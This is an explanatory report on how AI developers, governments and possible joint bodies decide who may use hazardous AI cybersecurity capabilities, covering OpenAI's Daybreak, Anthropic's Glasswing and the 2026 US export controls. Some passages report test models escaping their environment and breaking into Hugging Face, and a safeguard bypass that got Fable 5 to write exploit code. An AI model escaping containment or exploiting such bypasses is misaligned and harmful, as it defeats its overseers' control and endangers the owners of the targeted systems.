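# Joint bodies for controlling access to dangerous AI capabilities

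## What an access decision involves and who the parties are

An access decision determines who may use a hazardous AI capability and on what conditions. A hazardous capability is something an AI system can do that would cause serious harm if misused, such as building a working cyberattack or helping to design a pathogen. Most hazardous capabilities also have legitimate uses, which would be lost if nobody had access. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build the most capable systems, let only vetted customers use their strongest computer security tools.

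At present, the company that built an AI system usually decides who may use its hazardous capabilities and on what conditions, sometimes under pressure from a government. An access body is a standing organisation with several members that would take over this decision, so that no single party has to enforce the conditions alone. Whether such a body could do better than a company or a government is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the job involves.

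Several groups want access, for different reasons. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, distinguishes defenders who look for flaws in their own systems from governments and outside testers who want to examine a model. Defenders' access is harder to control with conditions, because they use the capability where the developer cannot see it.

### Why the same search serves defence and attack

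A large program nearly always contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do something the programmers meant to prevent, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. To find such a flaw, a model reads the code and looks for a place where a check might fail. It then tests whether the flaw is real by writing and running an exploit, a small program meant to trigger the failure.

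A defender needs all of those steps. A working exploit shows software maintainers, who have little time for false reports, that the flaw is real, and it is a good test of whether a repair holds. An attacker needs the same steps but stops before the repair. The two differ in who owns the system and what happens to the finding afterwards, and neither can be determined from the code.

In November 2026 OpenAI offered a limited number of customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two conflicting press accounts of the model's trial run on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CyberScoop reported that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported that it prepared patches covering 948 potential issues and that the hunt cost $1.2 million. On TechCrunch's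 figures the work cost under $1,300 an item, and an attacker with the same model would presumably pay about the same.

Defenders do seem to benefit, though much of the evidence reaches the public through the companies that sell the models. Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules on Who Gets Early Access* (2026) summarises an Anthropic case study in which the cable company Comcast ran Anthropic's Mythos model over 258 systems and about 170 million lines of code. Comcast caught a critical login flaw before anyone exploited it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report from CERT-EU and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, in which software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues found by AI models and confirmed 95% of them. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws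 in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed, so attackers had apparently found some of the flaws first.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, describes the resulting dilemma for states whose companies build such models: allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify a restriction.

### What each party wants and knows

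The developer is the company that trained the model and holds its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It wants revenue and a good reputation with defenders, and it does not want its model used to cause a blackout. According to RUSI, developers also have a commercial motive to stay close to Washington, because giving the US government early access can bring them an advantage in procurement. The developer knows the model better than any outsider and can see the requests that customers send to its servers, but it cannot see whether a customer has permission to attack the network being tested. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its security programme, that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

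A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work or offers it to its own users. It wants the strongest version with the fewest interruptions. It knows its clients and its purpose but often knows little about how the developer judges it. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not understand what type of access they have received. A deployer is untrusted if others cannot verify enough about it to rely on its promise to keep the conditions, whether or not it means harm. It could be a front for a criminal group, an honest start-up with no track record, or a careless contractor.

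The deployer's users may be its own analysts or the customers of a product built on the model. They know their particular task better than the deployer's managers do. Many of them will never sign anything with the developer, and the deployer can keep a promise made on their behalf only to the extent that it controls what they do.

Governments want access for their own defenders but not for their adversaries. Some hold intelligence about attackers that they will not share with a company. Governments are also customers. OpenAI says it has given access to NATO's communications agency and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Their interests differ, partly because a government with no leading developer in its country worries about losing access. A US export-control directive showed that this could happen in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to switch off two models for every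 customer.

The people who bear the harm, such as households on a power company's network or savers at a bank, have the least information and no contract with anyone. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, many of them through familiar weaknesses that institutions had left unrepaired for years. These people are harmed when an attacker gets the capability, but also when a defender is refused it and the flaw stays open. Comcast staff warned of the second danger in a May paper, which said that ad hoc access could leave "entire segments of critical infrastructure" vulnerable.

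### How a developer gives access, and what it can take back

Most customers use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and receives requests over the internet. A hosted model normally refuses a good deal of security work. Some refusals come from the model itself, and others come from a separate system that blocks or reroutes the request before the model finishes an answer.

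A trusted-access programme is a developer's own scheme for giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as reviewing code or analysing malware. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on more models, gives access to specialised ones, and covers exploit development and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. After approval, the customer must still turn Daybreak on for a given project or request before it takes effect.

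| Form of access | What the user gets | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, usual refusals | Answers to ordinary requests, including some security work | Yes |
| Hosted model, reduced refusals | The same model with fewer blocks, for approved users | Yes |
| Hosted specialised model | A model built for security work, after separate approval | Yes |
| Copied weights | The model itself, to run and alter anywhere | No |

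The last row matters most for any access body. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once weights leave a provider's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore proposes that the most capable systems should reach users only through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logs and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models, seems to accept this reasoning, since it put its hacking agent, Laser, behind a vetted-access programme in November 2026.

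Withdrawing a customer's access blocks further requests, but the customer still knows about every flaw it has found and keeps every exploit it has built.

### Five tasks, followed through one applicant

An access regime has to set criteria, decide on applicants, monitor use, suspend access, and hear appeals. Suppose a regional security firm tests the networks of several power companies and wants a model to search their control software for flaws and confirm them by building exploits. The rules in this example are the real rules of Daybreak, which OpenAI publishes in some detail.

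Somebody must first write down who qualifies. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It publishes no weights or thresholds for these factors, so the firm cannot tell in advance how much its power-company clients will count. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those excluded. Elizabeth Chernow, a policy executive at Comcast, called in September for published rules on which defenders get early access. In August, De Mooy complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had still not published its criteria for choosing approved organisations.

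Criteria also determine what the permission covers. The firm's own staff may use Daybreak on a client's network if the client has explicitly authorised the test. But the firm may not build Daybreak into a monitoring product that the power companies run themselves, because OpenAI forbids reselling Daybreak, embedding it in products or passing on access to it. OpenAI directs applicants who want to do these things to a separate partner programme.

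The next step is the decision on the application. Exploit work requires Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, and GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. The firm describes its skills and planned work, and someone confirms their identity with a government-issued document. Paying does not guarantee a place. The decision-maker can make the mistake of admitting a front company or rejecting a good firm. The first mistake is much more likely to be discovered, because nobody reports that a rejected firm would have prevented a break-in. A decision-maker who is held accountable only for mistakes that are discovered will probably be too strict with small, little-known applicants like this one.

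Suppose OpenAI approves the firm. It must then monitor how the firm uses the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, and The Vanguard USA reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Under the participant terms that OpenAI had posted in August 2026, the customer must also report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. Now suppose a tester at the firm directs the model at a substation controller whose address is not in the client's letter of authorisation. In OpenAI's logs, this would look much like the previous day's permitted test, because the letter is in the firm's files. The power company could tell the two tests apart, but it does not see the logs.

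If OpenAI does notice, it can suspend the firm at once. The terms allow it to take any action it deems necessary, "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund or demanding further assurances. The main advantage of this arrangement is speed, but a suspension also harms the power company, whose half-finished test stops too. The firm must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties from any use that breaks the terms, and the usual cap on what a customer can owe does not apply.

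Now suppose that the substation belonged to a business the client had just bought, and the client had meant to include it. The firm has a fair case, but the August terms provide no appeal and name nobody outside OpenAI who could hear it. The experience of individual applicants gives some idea of the difficulty. OpenAI tells those who fail its identity check that support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. When its own technical fault led it to remove some users' access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply, without promising approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes holding approval for over a month, losing it to the fault, and then failing the new check. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had good grounds the second time,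 but the user had no way to find out.

The five tasks can be split among different parties. A developer can easily monitor use because requests pass through its servers, but it would struggle to judge complaints about its own suspensions impartially.

### Conditionality, and what it means to hold it

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient's conduct and withholding or withdrawing it after a breach. The security firm gets access to Daybreak Red on condition that it tests only authorised systems, keeps the tool among its own staff and reports trouble promptly. The arrangement restrains an untrusted deployer only if the deployer expects to lose access for breaking the rules. When the developer enforces the conditions, that expectation depends on the developer's willingness to cut off a paying customer, which in this case protects a power grid.

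An intermediary holds the conditions when it, rather than the developer or the deployer, decides whether a breach has occurred and whether access stops. The developer would agree beforehand to carry out the intermediary's rulings, even if that meant cutting off a customer it wanted to keep or restoring one it wanted to drop. If the intermediary can only recommend a suspension, it is an adviser, and the developer still holds the conditions. The intermediary also needs enough information to judge a breach, which in the substation case would mean having both OpenAI's logs and the client's letter. Because a hosted model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, a ruling takes effect only if the developer obeys it or the intermediary has its own technical means of stopping the service.

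### Who should decide, and who decides in December 2026

Opinion on who should make access decisions falls into four camps. The first wants developers to decide, as OpenAI does through Daybreak and Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, arguing that developers know their models and can act within minutes. The second wants governments to decide, arguing that tools for cyberattack are a matter of national security and that a private company has no mandate to ration them. The third wants broad access and stronger defences. In TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, supports this view, arguing that security comes from wide access rather than technological barriers. The fourth wants a neutral joint body to control the conditions of access, so that no single company or state can change them to its own advantage.

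As far as public reports show, no such joint body was operating at the start of December 2026. The closest was a planned standards body, which OpenAI said on 15 September it was working on with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a report in The Information that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The reports do not mention decisions about who may use a model, and the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

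Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a related design in the summer. TechCentral describes an industry-funded body with US government backing and a mostly independent board, which would test advanced models and might eventually decide whether they could go on the American market. Choosing among the customers of a model already in service would be a separate task, and the developer would still decide on the security firm's application.

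International efforts are at an earlier stage. In September, 22 leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, though neither the United States nor China signed. Singapore then proposed a UN framework convention. RUSI lists several existing groups that could take up common access standards, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. It finds that none is yet responsible for the question of government access. Biometric Update reports that, for now, each provider sets its own criteria for who counts as a trusted user and when that user's access stops.

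## Developers should decide

The first camp would leave access decisions with the company that built the model. Its best argument is that nobody else knows the model as well. In August 2026 OpenAI tested how often its models carried out requests for advanced attack work, such as linking several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate blocking system, as it does for Daybreak Blue customers, the figure rose only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI ran the test itself, but the results suggest that nearly all of Sol's refusals came from its training. If an outside body had ordered OpenAI to switch off the blocking system for a trusted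 customer, Sol would still have refused almost all of these requests.

Because the developer runs the servers, it has several possible responses short of expelling a customer. OpenAI's action plan of April 2026, which TechInformed summarises, lists stricter blocking, smaller quotas, a new identity check, a lower tier and finally removal. These measures can take effect quickly. When a customer's administrator changes a Daybreak setting, OpenAI's servers apply the change within about 15 minutes, and a suspension presumably takes no longer.

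The developer can also change what the customer receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly. Anthropic therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background of some security products, so that the user receives only a finding or a suggested patch. A hospital can benefit from such a product without being able to ask Mythos for an exploit.

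Finally, the developer takes the blame when something goes wrong, which gives it a reason to be careful. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that during the summer, models OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then used a simulation of the incident in training GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the new model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Blame seems to have prompted a correction, but OpenAI had not foreseen the break-in, even though it knew these models best.

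### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access is a scheme for making these decisions methodically. Its aim is to give defenders a lead over attackers, so a developer that follows it has to plan how a capability will reach defenders as well as how to keep it from everyone else. The scheme offers three approaches, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote access.** For low-risk capabilities, the developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies.
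- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, the developer checks who the users are, controls which functions they get and monitors what they do.
- **Deny by default.** For the highest risks, such as a capability that would give its user the attacking power of a state, only a few selected defenders get in. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments do.

To choose between them, the developer first assesses what the model can do, including what other people could build on top of it. It then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software. Next it assesses how securely each possible user could handle the capability and how much damage an attack on that user would cause. A large cloud company scores high on both.

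Small water utilities are a difficult case because an attack on one could be very harmful, but the utility may be unable to protect a powerful tool. The model's owner could instead keep the model and test the utility's network as a service. OpenAI's April plan would reach such operators through managed security providers, which look after many clients' networks. TechInformed points out that this shifts much of the oversight risk to the providers, whose remote-management software is already a frequent target for attackers.

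Refusing everyone access also carries risks, because attackers can turn to open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model or build their own, and defenders would then face them with weaker tools. The scheme sets no fixed point at which developers should stop managing access and start denying it, so two careful developers can both follow it and still disagree, as Anthropic and OpenAI more or less did in April 2026.

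### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started close to denial by default. On 7 April it said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

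The partners could use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They were to share their findings with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

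On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic was looking for organisations where a security breach would be catastrophic, and for most partners it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

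That number comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, which is much easier than fixing them. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved to checking, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find. Some of the patching did not need Mythos. CyberScoop reports that customers of Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with a programme that anyone with a paid account can apply to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Glasswing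 members moved into this top tier without needing new approval for current models.

Access has become cheaper as well as wider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version cost $8 and $40 per million tokens by late November, about a third of the April price. For an organisation seeking verification, passing the checks is now probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

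OpenAI began nearer the middle of the scale. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme behind Daybreak, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added higher tiers and the GPT-5.4-Cyber model, and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations then getting access to Mythos Preview.

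An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and prove their identity. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key, a small sign-in device that an attacker cannot copy remotely. Someone who no longer meets these requirements can lose access and then has to apply again. Organisations go through a separate process. Daybreak is not available in every region.

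The programme gives customers the least extra access to OpenAI's strongest general models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August after tests showed critical hacking abilities. Daybreak Blue customers can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as everybody else, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. But by late November, it also offered reduced refusals on the later GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 only to Red customers. Blue customers therefore had to use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or older models for work that the safeguards would block.

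GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, is even more restricted. OpenAI rated it "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, and planned to extend access from the first few customers to all Red customers over the following weeks. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, OpenAI is being too cautious with defenders whose identity it has already checked.

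### The two programmes on the five tasks

By December the two programmes had become similar, with tiers, identity checks and a specialised top level. They still divide the five tasks of an access regime somewhat differently.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Lists the evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant | Names the factors it weighs, without thresholds |
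| Deciding | Aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access; sets no target for Specialized Access | Approves Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber separately |
| Monitoring | Requires customers to let it retain data, with some exemptions; staff review automated alerts | Adds monitoring for cyber tasks and compares the model's behaviour with the user's authorisation |
| Suspending | May narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion | May end access at its sole discretion, or use milder steps |
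| Hearing appeals | Lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days | May offer another attempt, but support staff cannot override a result |

OpenAI would consider the regional security firm that tests power companies for Daybreak Red, while Anthropic would probably send it to Specialized Access, because the firm wants to attack the control systems of a power grid. To get in, the firm would have to show what it could not do in the tier below. It would then need a separate approval to serve clients, who could receive finished reports but never prompt the model or see its raw output.

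Anthropic at least lists what the firm should send. For Red Team Access, a testing company can qualify with one of several credentials in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller company without any of these can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or test report. This is reasonable for an honest start-up with no track record, although a very new one could still fail. Anthropic can also refuse a company that sends the right documents.

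### How ENISA got access

Glasswing's first members were mostly American. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes European allies asking why a private American company was making decisions so important to their national security.

OpenAI approached the EU first. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

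Anthropic made its own offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU had to set up a secure way of using the model before the agency could start. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that another issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

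The June export-control directive then interrupted the talks. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to effective access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, for defensive purposes only and without access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

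Critics of developer control can fairly cite the first seven weeks, between the launch and the San Francisco meeting, when Anthropic had chosen its partners and ENISA was not among them. The later delay had several causes, including European security arrangements and a US government order, and another decision-maker might well have faced both.

### Objections, and what the developers reply

The objection that Anthropic's access criteria are secret is weaker than it was in the spring. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations had to lobby the company privately for access in the two months after Glasswing's launch. A developer might defend secrecy by arguing that published thresholds help a front company tailor its application, but Anthropic's evidence list suggests that this risk is manageable. The company asks for proof that it can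 check independently, such as an accreditation or an entry in a public register, which is much harder to fake than a statement of good intentions.

An applicant may know what evidence to send and still not know why its application failed. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several grounds on which an organisation might not qualify, including a legal environment in which someone could compel access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. By early December the list was no longer on the page. These grounds involve political judgements about governments and their agencies, which an applicant has more reason to contest than a finding that a certificate is missing.

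An applicant would have nowhere independent to contest a developer's decisions. Anthropic tells rejected applicants to apply again with stronger evidence, and those that qualify for a lower tier keep that access in the meantime. Reapplying is useful if the first application was incomplete, but if Anthropic misjudged a good application, the same company reviews the second one. Reapplying is also a poor remedy for a firm that loses access halfway through a test.

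Developers have more trouble answering the objection that selective access gives some companies a commercial advantage. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into products and services they sell. These partners include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all three of which were also launch partners in Glasswing. A rival security company outside both programmes has to compete with products it cannot match. Axios observes that selective access also lets developers make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that a badly designed version of Glasswing could turn into a cartel, with competitors begging for licences that Anthropic and other established companies have reasons to withhold.

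Anthropic replies that the fastest way to protect hospitals and utilities is to build Mythos into tools they already use, and those tools come from established vendors. This is a plausible reason for starting with the big vendors, but not for making a smaller vendor with an equally good product wait. Anthropic has gradually widened the range of products eligible to use Mythos. In October it accepted applications only from managed services, in which the vendor's own staff run the model. By December it also accepted some defensive products that customers use themselves, provided the customers cannot direct the model.

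Both companies also subsidise access. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security in August, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. These subsidies help defenders who could not otherwise afford access. They also bring in future customers, and credits for a company's own model presumably cost it less than their face value.

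Two developers can also reach different decisions on the same applicant. In the clearest public example, OpenAI was offering the European Commission access while Anthropic was still turning down a meeting. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies were offering different models. OpenAI nevertheless presented the difference as one of principle, saying that it designs mechanisms to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access", which Free Systems reads as a dig at Glasswing. Automated identity checks reduce favouritism at the lower tiers, but for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also picked its first customers.

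Some disagreement between developers is useful because a good applicant wrongly rejected by one can try the other, but a bad applicant can do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer wrongly rejects one good applicant in five and wrongly admits one front company in twenty, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would reject the same good applicant only 4% of the time, but a front company that applied to both would get in somewhere almost 10% of the time, rather than 5% with either one alone. In practice, the developers check similar documents and would often make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. Still, a careful developer cannot prevent the harm if the other is careless, and at least one group has already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor.

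Anthropic's broader reply is that company control was a stopgap. In June it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. It also said at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such large-scale security work.

Anthropic already shares the decision at the top tier. Just Security reports that the Trump administration opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic now reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. A German company that tests power grids would therefore face scrutiny from a foreign government as well as a foreign supplier.

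## Governments should decide

The second camp would give the final decision to a government. A developer can turn away only its own customers, so a front company that it rejects can try another developer. A government can impose the same rule on every developer in its territory. Governments have also spent decades checking dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, before release. De Mooy, who criticises how Washington has reviewed AI models, concedes this and agrees that checking advanced AI before release is reasonable in principle.

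A government can also punish misuse. Somebody who wants a model for a single attack will not much mind losing access afterwards, but the threat of prison might deter them, provided American police can reach them. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

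Governments' intelligence about attackers may be the best argument for letting them decide. The documents Anthropic accepts from applicants would probably not reveal that an applicant's parent company works closely with a foreign army, but an intelligence agency might know. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials were right, but a developer would struggle to investigate such links alone.

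Finally, voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. On 12 June, while complying with a government order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. It thought the order did not meet those standards.

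### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

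Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

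Trump's order expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel they must comply with the review periods and the trusted-partner tier. The firm also thought it significant that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The NSA probably understands attackers better than any other agency, but it also carries out attacks. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA may therefore want to use some of the models it selects for review.

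### A federal version of differential access

The order also outlines a federal differential-access programme. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 30 days to start helping defenders obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The help is meant for public bodies at every level of government and for organisations that run essential services, including small ones such as rural hospitals, local banks and water companies. Many of these would be unlikely to make a developer's first list of partners.

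The programme also includes a voluntary clearinghouse for AI companies and infrastructure operators, led by the Treasury. Its staff would coordinate the search for software flaws so that several teams do not scan the same program. The staff would also confirm the flaws found and decide which patches to distribute first. Small water utilities could then receive patches for their pump software without needing access to a model.

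The programme has large gaps as a method for deciding who gets access. Trump set no criteria for when access is appropriate and gave CISA no new money for it. He asked the budget office only to look for existing grants that could support developers of AI tools that find flaws. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a rural hospital that CISA passed over could not sue under it.

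### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

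*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick described this danger in the letter. But he did not explain what had made it urgent that Friday. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

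Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone. An order aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off American hospitals and banks, and Glasswing partners lost Mythos because of a flaw found in Fable. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was delaying legitimate defensive work.

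#### Was the bypass dangerous?

Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the government has not published any evidence against it.

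Defenders of the directive can reply that officials did not know this on 12 June. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a more thorough bypass of Fable's safeguards could have given the public something close to Mythos. The government could undo a two-week shutdown, but nobody could have recalled any exploits attackers built in the meantime. This is a good argument for a short emergency stop, but a weaker one for cutting off Mythos's vetted partners, who already had the more capable version with the government's knowledge.

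Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first. Anthropic is drafting the full framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A government could use such a scale too, but might not want the companies it supervises to write it.

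### The exemption of 26 June and the lifting on 30 June

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own. Semafor reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls still applied to everyone else. Lutnick did not mention Fable, the version with more safeguards. It stayed off for longer, presumably because Anthropic sold it to anyone, whereas it could list every user of Mythos.

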